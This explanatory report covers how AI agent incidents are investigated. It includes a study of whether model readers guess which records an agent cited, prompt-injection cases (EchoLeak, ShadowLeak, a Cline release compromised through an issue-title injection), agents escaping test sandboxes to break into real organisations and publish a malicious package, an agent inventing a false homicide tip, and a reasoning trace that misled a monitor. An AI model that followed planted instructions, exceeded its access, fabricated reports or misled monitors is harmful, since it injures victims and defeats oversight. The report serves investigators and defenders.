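The readers received one of two sets of evidence. Both had the tool log and the agent's account of its actions, but only one had a table showing that `in-3` referred to `act-01.result`. The evidence supports these answers:

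| Question | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Was the account number in the user's request? | Cannot tell, because the request is missing | Cannot tell, because the request is missing |
| Which earlier records contain it? | The bill | The bill |
| Which of them did the agent cite? | Cannot tell, because `in-3` could refer to another record | The bill |

The payment's result also repeats the account number, but it does not count for the second question because the agent had not yet received that result when it chose the action.

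Yun and colleagues define the answer to the third question as the overlap between two sets:

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) for each identifier *b* in the Basis field}

*H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, and *m* is the table that converts an identifier into a record. In rcase-001, *H* contains only the bill. The table shows that *m*(`in-3`) is also the bill, so *J* contains only the bill. Without the table, *m*(`in-3`) is unknown. If no earlier record had contained the value, *J* would have been empty with or without the table.

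Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two readers, named the bill both times, and both answers matched the full record. But its answer without the table was a guess, because nothing in the evidence established what `in-3` meant.

The table's link is an example of evidence binding, a preserved connection between an identifier in a log and the exact record it refers to. Identifiers such as `in-3` are meaningful only within one run, so the connection must also record which run they came from.

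### Correct answers that the evidence did not support

In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table. The correct response was to decline. Yun and colleagues gave these cases to Sonnet and to GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without the table:

| Reader and evidence | Correctly declined | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported assertions that matched the full record |
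|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

Without the table, Sonnet listed every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. It also guessed which record the agent had cited, and 22 of its 26 guesses were correct. An investigator with the same evidence could not have told which four were wrong, so the guesses were not good enough to act on. Luna was wrong in 9 of its 21 guesses.

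A test that checked only whether answers were right would have missed most of this problem. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number justified by the available evidence from 26 to 49. In many cases, the table provided the evidence for an answer Sonnet had already guessed.

Asking a second model to confirm the answer does not solve this, because two models can agree by making the same plausible assumption. Without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases where it happened to match the full record.

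When the identifiers were replaced with meaningless labels to make guessing harder, Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, while Sonnet's stayed at 26. Each reader answered only once under each condition, so some of Luna's change could be due to chance.

Even with the table, each reader gave 15 answers out of 64 that the evidence did not justify. The conditions with a table, including those with the new labels, produced 58 such answers in total. In 26 the reader added a record that did not belong, in 21 it declined to answer although the evidence was sufficient, and in 6 it left out part of the answer.

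An agent's account of itself can also affect a reader's answers to other questions. In a separate comparison, Yun and colleagues gave the AI readers either the tool log alone or the log with the agent's explanation, Basis field and note. Both versions left out the user's request, so the readers should have declined to say whether it contained the value. Luna answered anyway in one case without the agent's account and in nine with it. Sonnet declined every time, so this weakness may be specific to Luna. The account did not help either reader find the earlier records. Luna gave 60 complete answers to that question without the account and 55 with it, and Sonnet gave 64 and 63.

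### Checking the findings with ordinary software

Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searched the records for the exact value and looked up the identifiers in the table. It answered or declined correctly in all 64 cases, with and without the table. Without the table, the program reported that the Basis field was missing in 18 cases, found no cited source in 18 and declined in 28. With the table, it identified a source in 24 cases, found none in 22 and again reported the field missing in 18.

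The perfect score overstates the program's ability because the program follows the same rules that define a correct answer. The program also needs an exact match, including capitalization. If an agent reformatted an account number or a memory system reworded an instruction, the program would not connect the two versions. A language model could suggest that connection for an investigator to check.

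Investigators can reasonably let a model search for possible links, then use ordinary software to verify those that depend on exact values and identifiers. Collected evidence can also contain instructions aimed at an AI investigator. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima recommends human review, among other safeguards, to address this risk.

The software can check only the links that someone has preserved. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the original tool calls and results in order, the user's request, the agent's account, and the table that connects identifiers to records. Each serves a different purpose. For example, the table might show that `in-1` refers to the user's request, but the investigator still needs the request itself to know what the user asked. File hashes can help reveal later changes to the records but cannot restore missing links.

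A report should also keep three results separate: the agent cited no matching source, the agent left the field out, and the evidence is insufficient to tell. A reader who sees only "no source found" could mistake missing evidence for a finding about the agent. Listing the records used for each finding also helps. In rcase-001, Sonnet's answer was a guess, and the table would support it with no change to its wording.

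### Limits of the study

All 64 cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the tables deliberately, so the results do not show how often real systems lose them. No human investigators took part, so the study does not show whether people would make fewer unsupported claims than the models, or whether the tables would speed up their work. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and a model that reasoned first might decline more often.

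Even a supported answer to the third question establishes only what the agent cited. The Basis field is also the agent's own account, and the agent might have listed the bill for a payment it made for another reason. Yun and colleagues did not test internal causes. In an earlier experiment on the same set of runs, they removed a suspect text and reran the case. Only one case qualified, and the harm did not recur in any of its four reruns, two unchanged and two without the text, so they could not tell whether the text had any effect.

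## What investigators could establish in real incidents

Yun and colleagues could score every answer because they had the complete record of each simulated run. Investigators of real incidents have only the records that the software and its owners kept, and outsiders learn only what someone publishes. The published cases include demonstrations by security researchers, an attack that reached the users of a coding tool, and several incidents in which an AI company's own agent broke into real systems with no attacker involved.

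### Two demonstrations and a faulty audit log

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. In the demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and put internal data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, and that request delivered the data to the outsider.

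The researchers controlled both the email and the receiving address, so they could be sure of the whole sequence of events. A real victim would have had the email, unless someone had deleted it, and perhaps a record of the browser's request. That request went through a Microsoft service, so it would have looked like normal traffic. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected, but did not publish the search behind that statement.

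ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, left the customer with even less evidence. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and send them to an outside address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the data never crossed the customer's network. The customer could have found the email and perhaps Gmail's record of the agent's access, but only OpenAI could have recorded the data leaving. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware disclosed it.

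Both cases show what evidence an attack on a real victim would probably have left and who would probably have held it, though neither is evidence that such an attack took place.

A fault in Copilot's audit log shows that even expected records can be missing. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarise a file without logging the access if the user asked it not to link to the file in its answer. An investigator checking the log for access to a confidential document could therefore have found nothing and wrongly cleared the user. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, did not plan to notify customers, who would then have had no reason to doubt their older logs.

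### The altered Cline release

Cline is an AI coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an attack that reached its users. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone released a new version of the program using a compromised token, a secret that lets its holder publish. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the token.

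Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises another site's account. Fewer than 4,000 machines could have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once.

The suspected route began with an agent that Cline had set up in December to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can file. The agent used Claude and could run shell commands. According to Cline, an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title to make the agent tamper with temporary files that the nightly release job also used. That job had access to the publishing tokens.

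The published evidence for this chain gets stronger towards the end:

| Step | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone planted instructions in an issue | An outside account names a GitHub user, but the post-mortem does not reproduce the issue |
| The agent followed them | The post-mortem includes no agent transcript |
| The tampering reached the release job | Cline credits a researcher, Adnan Khan, with finding signs of compromise in its nightly jobs |
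| Someone obtained the token | A third party later published with it |
| The release was altered | Cline compared its files with those of the previous release |

Cline says only that an attacker "could" take the first two steps. The signs in the nightly jobs make the injection a likely explanation for the stolen token, but the post-mortem does not prove that the agent followed instructions in a particular title.

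It is also unclear who was responsible. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and made it public on 9 February, after Cline failed to act on the report. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan says the tests ran on a mirror of Cline's repository, not the original. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims that another user, `glthub-actions`, found Khan's demonstration before its publication and used it to steal the credentials. Cline says only that "a third party" published the release, which leaves open whether the person who stole the token also used it.

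Cline could say much more about the damage. The main program file in the altered release had the same hash as in the previous one, and the only changes were a new version number and the command that installed OpenClaw. Cline also checked every release from 21 December to 17 February across its four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised release. It compared the npm packages file by file with the source code and matched the other releases to authorised records. This is good evidence of what reached users, and it does not depend on knowing what the agent had read.

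The attack succeeded partly because Cline took an empty list of tokens to mean that none were active. After Khan's disclosure, Cline tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens. The exposed token was still active, but that page did not show it.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

The remaining investigations involved no attacker and no planted text. They are relevant because the companies took weeks or months to notice what had happened, even though they had detailed transcripts of their own agents, records that victims of an attack often lack.

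On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

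In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had the transcripts, but neither it nor the partner that built the tests knew the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

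The first search also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

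That result is reassuring, but it rests on only four incidents. If they were a random sample, a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The sample was probably not random, because earlier searches had already found these incidents, so they may have been easier to detect.

### How the explanation changed

Anthropic's first explanation relied heavily on Claude's reasoning traces. In July, it reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic then reran the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. By September, it had changed its view, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims".

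| Model | Explanation in July | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It stopped when it realised that its target was real | It continued the attack in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it | It attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack |

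The Mythos 5 reruns are evidence against the model's stated reason. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident, one at a time. These copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to recognise that the system was real.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a possible sign that newer models behave better. The transcript was accurate about that run, but the reruns suggested that the good outcome was partly luck.

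Anthropic had the model weights, the training data and the complete transcripts, but found no single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examining the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that its statements might not match that state. Anthropic was also investigating itself, although it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Mythos 5's reasoning could also mislead a second model. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads reasoning traces after a run and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because the trace led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

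### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) extended the search to less serious behaviour. The October report groups the cases into four kinds: exploiting software flaws to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on a web tool.

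The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips. Claude submitted the form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene.

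Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police therefore had its text, which read like a message from an uncertain witness. Anthropic had the agent's task and the page it had visited. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The supposed witness therefore had no description to match, which is good evidence that Claude made up the sighting.

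The agent's instructions help explain the action. Among other things, they prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. An investigator can compare this gap with what Claude did, but cannot tell from the instructions alone whether a clearer rule would have prevented the action. Finding that out would require reruns like those in the break-in cases.

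The order of Anthropic's search probably contributed to the delay. According to Park (2026), a Korean summary of the October report posted on the forum PyTorchKR, Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then moved to tests with intentional internet access, and later to less serious behaviour. The tip came from a test that was supposed to use live websites, so a search for unexpected internet access would not have singled it out.

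Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents first or independently. Park reports that Anthropic discovered the use of link shorteners internally, but that the operator of one of them, da.gd, also reported it. The owner of a form that receives one plausible message has much less reason to investigate.

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also left out some details of each case. These omissions protect the organisations but make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's account against other records.

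### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

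OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which is responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

The two cases had different delays:

| Interval | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
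|---|---|---|
| From the action to the AI company noticing | 72 days | At most 54 days |
| From the company noticing to its first notice | 9 days | At least 29 days |
| From that notice to staff seeing it | Not published | About a day and a half |

The Philadelphia figures take the discovery date, 28 September, from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and the notification date, 7 October, from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In both cases, for most of the first interval, the evidence was already in stored records, but nobody had yet examined them for this purpose. The later delays in Australia had more to do with how the organisations communicated.

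OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence" that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. It offered to provide supporting evidence.

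By 15 September, Services Australia had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This supported OpenAI's account of how the agent got in, but not its account of what the agent did in June. To check the second account, the agency would need server logs from June or the agent transcript. A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as those records are complete. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was also cautious in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

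The government said publicly that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised, so the full extent of the breach was still uncertain when the government revealed it in September.

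### What evidence each case had

| Case | How it came to light | Main records | What they established | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Researchers looked for flaws | The planted email and the data received | The attack could work | How Microsoft ruled out real victims |
| ShadowLeak (demonstration) | Researchers looked for flaws | The planted email and the data received | Data could leave from OpenAI's servers | What a real victim could have obtained from OpenAI |
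| Copilot audit fault (logging error) | A researcher compared Copilot's actions with the log | Audit entries | The log could omit access to a file | Which past entries were missing |
| Cline (attack on real users) | Khan disclosed the flaw, and a malicious release followed | Packages, source code and release records | What changed in the release | Which text the agent followed, and who stole the token |
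| Anthropic break-ins (no attacker) | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts, model weights and reruns | What the agents did, and that one stated reason was unreliable | A root cause in training |
| Philadelphia tip (no attacker) | Anthropic searched its test logs | The agent's instructions, the web page and the tip | Claude invented the tip | Whether clearer instructions would have prevented it |
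| Medicare (no attacker) | OpenAI reviewed past runs | OpenAI's records of the run, and the agency's tests | How the agent got in | Independent confirmation of everything it accessed |

The Cline attack is the only one in the table on real users, and it has the least published evidence about the model's choice. Cline's records documented software changes well, but the public evidence does not include the text that entered the model's context window. Anthropic had the equivalent text for its own runs and could test explanations by changing it.

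### Why the published cases cannot show how common the gap is

The table is not evidence that investigators usually recover most of the causal chain, because an incident can appear in it only if someone noticed it, kept enough evidence to describe it, and published the result.

If good records make an attack easier to notice, published cases will overstate how often victims have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims had complete agent transcripts for 100 of 1,000 attacks, and that they noticed 30% of the attacks with transcripts but only 2% of the others. They would notice 30 attacks with transcripts and 18 without. Even if they published all 48, about 63% of published cases would have transcripts, compared with 10% of all attacks.

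Companies choose which cases to publish, and their choices can make investigations look more or less successful than they are. A company may prefer to describe incidents it can explain, and one that sells a new security tool may prefer demonstrations that existing tools would miss. Victims can also ask to keep their names or details private, as the organisations in Anthropic's report did.

Some incidents become known because they leave public traces. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that an outside group, Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known public German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident. If the agents had used a private service, outsiders might never have known.

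Anthropic's first search comes closer to providing a rate because the company disclosed how many runs it reviewed. Six of the 141,006 runs were part of the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. But the runs were security exercises, conducted without the usual safeguards, in which a model was told to attack something, and the search missed a fourth incident. The figure cannot be applied to office assistants that read email, and it does not measure how often a planted instruction succeeds.

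A better estimate would start with a random sample of agent sessions from ordinary use, including sessions that nobody had complained about. Investigators would also need to plant known attacks in the sample, without telling the people searching it, to measure how many attacks the searchers missed. The estimate would still cover only organisations that kept their sessions and agreed to share them.

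## Recording designs, official guidance and legal duties

Many gaps in the published cases result from decisions made before the incident about what the software would keep. Forensic readiness means arranging in advance to keep the records an investigation would need. Engineers, researchers and governments have all proposed which records to keep, but in their proposals, keeping the text that the model received is often optional.

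### A minimum record

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, set out six questions that an audit of an agent should answer. Each one calls for particular records:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Where did the risk enter? | The exact context window for every model call, with the source of each passage |
| How did it develop during the run? | Tool calls and results in order, and the text before and after any compaction |
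| Did it persist? | Memory writes and reads, with their full text |
| Did it spread to other agents? | Messages between agents, and tasks that one agent gives another |
| Why did the agent take the dangerous action? | The model's version, settings and original output, so that an investigator can attempt a replay |
| What damage followed? | The result of the action and the receiving service's own log |

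To establish who is responsible, an investigator also needs the user's request, the account the agent used, the permissions in force and any human approval.

These records are much less useful without evidence binding to connect them. For the finance agent's payment to account X, a linked record might look like this:

| Identifier | Content | Source or link |
|---|---|---|
| `p1` | General instructions, version 12 | Company settings |
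| `p2` | A request to pay the printing firm's bill | An accounts clerk, 09:58 |
| `p3` | The full text of the bill | Result of `call-1`, which opened `bill.pdf` |
| `call-2` | Pay £4,200 to account X | The model's response to `p1`, `p2` and `p3` |
| `ok-2` | No human approval needed | Company rule for bills under £5,000 |

An investigator could read `p3` to see whether the bill genuinely listed account X or contained an added line, and could use the text to test the line's effect in a replay.

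### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for the details of model and tool calls. Each operation gets a timed record called a span, and spans from the same request share an identifier, which gives investigators some of the links they need between records.

| Part of the minimum record | Under the conventions |
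|---|---|
| Model name and sampling settings | Recorded by default, where available |
| Tool name and call identifier | Recorded by default, where available |
| System prompt, messages and model output | Only if someone opts in |
| Tool arguments and results | Only if someone opts in |
| Who authorised the action, and under which rule | No dedicated field |

Standard monitoring leaves out prompt text by default because it may be sensitive and is often large. A company that kept the default settings would know that its finance agent had called the payment tool, but might not have the text of the bill or the account number in the call. Developers who opt in can record the text in the span, or store it separately and record only a reference to it.

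Busy applications often keep only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure speed, but a company that keeps a random 10% will have no record of about nine in ten attacks.

Recording the content does not establish what authorised an action. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) argues that tools of this kind document what an agent executed but not whether the evidence is enough to answer a particular question about a decision. In one of the paper's cases, from February 2026, Claude Code ran a command that wiped an online course platform, including 2.5 years of student submissions. The public record documents the destruction, but no single record shows what rules authorised it.

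### HANSARD's five recording points

A standard trace comes from the software under investigation. Sardianos and colleagues consider this the central problem, because a compromised agent, or someone who controls its logs, could leave out entries, reorder them or invent them. HANSARD, which they published in August 2026, moves the recording to five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act:

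1. A call to the model
2. A tool call
3. A message to another agent
4. A write to memory
5. The delegation of a task

The recorder at each point, called a witness, is ordinary software that does not follow instructions in the text it records. It signs its entries with a key held in protected hardware. When a passage arrives, the witness labels it with its source, and the agent cannot change the label later.

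The list does not include memory reads, although Leong's experiments showed that they are easy to miss. A retrieved memory should still appear in the record of the next model call, since it must enter the context window to influence the model. Its source label would then need to identify the memory entry.

Before the system starts work, its operator seals and publishes a plan called a readiness profile. The plan lists the channels the witnesses cover, the channels they are known not to cover, what the operator will save for replay, and how long it will keep the records. If an investigator later finds no record of an agent's messages, they can use the plan to tell whether the operator never arranged to record them or the records have gone missing.

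### Why an unchanged log may be incomplete

Each witness numbers its entries and links them with hashes. The hash of entry *n* depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

Here *H* is the function that computes the hash. Changing entry 42 changes its hash and every later one. The witnesses regularly publish a fingerprint of the log so far in a public record that accepts only additions, so someone who alters an old entry cannot hide the change by recalculating the chain.

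The chain covers only what entered it. If the logging software dropped the payment before calculating any hash, the remaining entries would still form a perfect chain. The sequence numbers address part of this problem:

| What happened | Hash chain | Sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the account number in entry 42 | Doesn't match the published fingerprint | No gap |
| The logging software lost entry 42 after the witness numbered it | May look intact | Jump from 41 to 43 |
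| The agent paid through a channel with no witness | Intact | No gap |
| The witness recorded a false account number | Intact | No gap |

A gap shows that something is missing but doesn't show what it was. The last two rows need evidence from elsewhere, such as the bank's own log. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation's records cannot guard against a dishonest recorder, and they rely on other organisations' records to expose inconsistencies.

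They also limit what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from a trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with checks for changes and gaps | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1 and a replay with a stated range of uncertainty | A claim about the cause |
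| E3 | E2 and independent witnesses in other organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

An operator that sealed nothing before the incident cannot get past E0, however good the later investigation is. This rule guards against confident accusations based on weak logs, but it seems too strict for some evidence. Cline had no such system, yet it could show what its altered release contained by comparing the published files.

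Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system", and they report no tests of it. It is unclear whether recording all five points would be practical for a busy company, or how to calibrate the design's live alarms and its joint-removal measure.

### Organising the evidence and checking for gaps

Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM, a graph that connects existing records and is named after the bill of materials, a list of a product's components. One layer holds the agent's models, tools and stored memory, and another records what happened during a run, including the agent's goals, context, reasoning and actions. An investigator finds a suspicious entry, traces its sources and effects through the graph, and checks details such as permissions.

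The researchers built Agent-BOM into OpenClaw and report that it reconstructed four composite attack scenarios. Agent-BOM treats the agent's reasoning as a step in the causal chain, while HANSARD stores the agent's explanation but draws no causal links from it. HANSARD's approach is safer because reasoning traces often leave out what influenced a model, though an investigator may still use Agent-BOM's links to decide what to test.

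Solozobov's Decision Evidence Maturity Model assesses whether the evidence about a decision is sufficient. Solozobov warns against the "container fallacy", the assumption that if a log exists, it must contain the evidence needed to answer a question. The model checks eight properties of the decision, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what data. It then places the organisation on one of five levels, from assembling evidence by hand after a complaint to continuously testing whether its evidence is sufficient.

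In a trial on 140 synthetic scenarios, average completeness ranged from 53.6% for groups of agents working across several systems to 100% for conventional software. Solozobov presents these figures as a check that the method runs, not as evidence of how complete real records are.

The method records what information the model had and what it was allowed to do, but doesn't try to reconstruct the model's reasoning. It still counts the reasoning property as complete in every scenario. Leaving that property out would lower the 53.6% to about 46%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an investigator could explain the model's choice.

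### Ten practices from US agencies

In October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance on incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, it followed a summer of break-ins by models from Google, Meta and other companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which Johnson describes as the government's preferred name for AI. It lists ten voluntary practices:

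| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour. 4. Check that the monitoring works and protect it |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and examine evidence. 6. Limit the harm and stop the agent's unwanted actions |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before agents start work again |
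| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Publish what others can learn from |

Some of the technical controls would also help an investigator. The agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could keep a record outside the agent's control. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. This makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind, but the logs are lost with each discarded machine unless someone has copied them elsewhere.

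The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the guidance particularly concerns unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

The definition of an "SI control incident" largely excludes attacks through text. Such an incident involves significant uninstructed actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. According to a footnote, an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed, so the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of such an incident.

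This distinction is hard to apply at the start of an investigation. When an agent sends a file to a stranger, its operator may not know whether someone planted an instruction. The operator has to investigate the cause before it can tell whether the event meets the definition, so it makes sense to preserve the same evidence either way.

NIST has planned work on attacks against AI separately from work on misuse and malfunction. The work on attacks would update existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance for organisations that use agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to ExecutiveGov, it lists accountability as one of five groups of risks.

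### What the guidance offers victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does tell developers to create channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents and provide information, and its practice 8 covers coordinating with them.

But these are voluntary instructions to the developer. They give a victim no enforceable right to the agent transcript, which may be the only record of why the attack happened. A victim may not know which developer to ask. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it. A reporting channel at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face at that stage.

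Parnes's criticism is therefore largely fair, although the document does not ignore victims. Victims still need their own plans. In a self-assessment, SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their incident plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. A good request would name the records in the minimum list and ask the developer to preserve them immediately, because negotiations over access could last longer than the developer normally keeps the records.

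### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some recording, mainly for high-risk systems. It has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that scores job applicants would normally be high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which also includes credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. An office assistant that summarises email or pays printing bills normally would not be.

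Four articles matter most to an investigator:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
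- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for logs under the control of the deployer, the organisation using the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also inform the provider and the authorities.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general limit is 15 days after learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

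Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include prompts or the context window. It lists fields in detail only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A provider's logs might therefore be useful for monitoring but lack the attacker's text.

Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Deleting a poisoned memory entry without keeping a copy could have that effect.

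The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the amended law before relying on these dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including reporting serious incidents, since August 2025.

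Sardianos and colleagues point out that the Act's logging duties rest on the assumption that an operator controls its own logs. When an incident involves agents from several companies, each company may have logs of only part of the chain of events. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume causation in some cases, so a claimant can't rely on it to make up for missing logs.

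### What courts ask of machine-generated evidence

In US federal courts, a party that offers a log must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is. If a computer process generated the log, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party do this by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) allow a qualified person to certify a record in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, which an examiner typically verifies with a hash. The other side can still argue that the original was wrong or incomplete.

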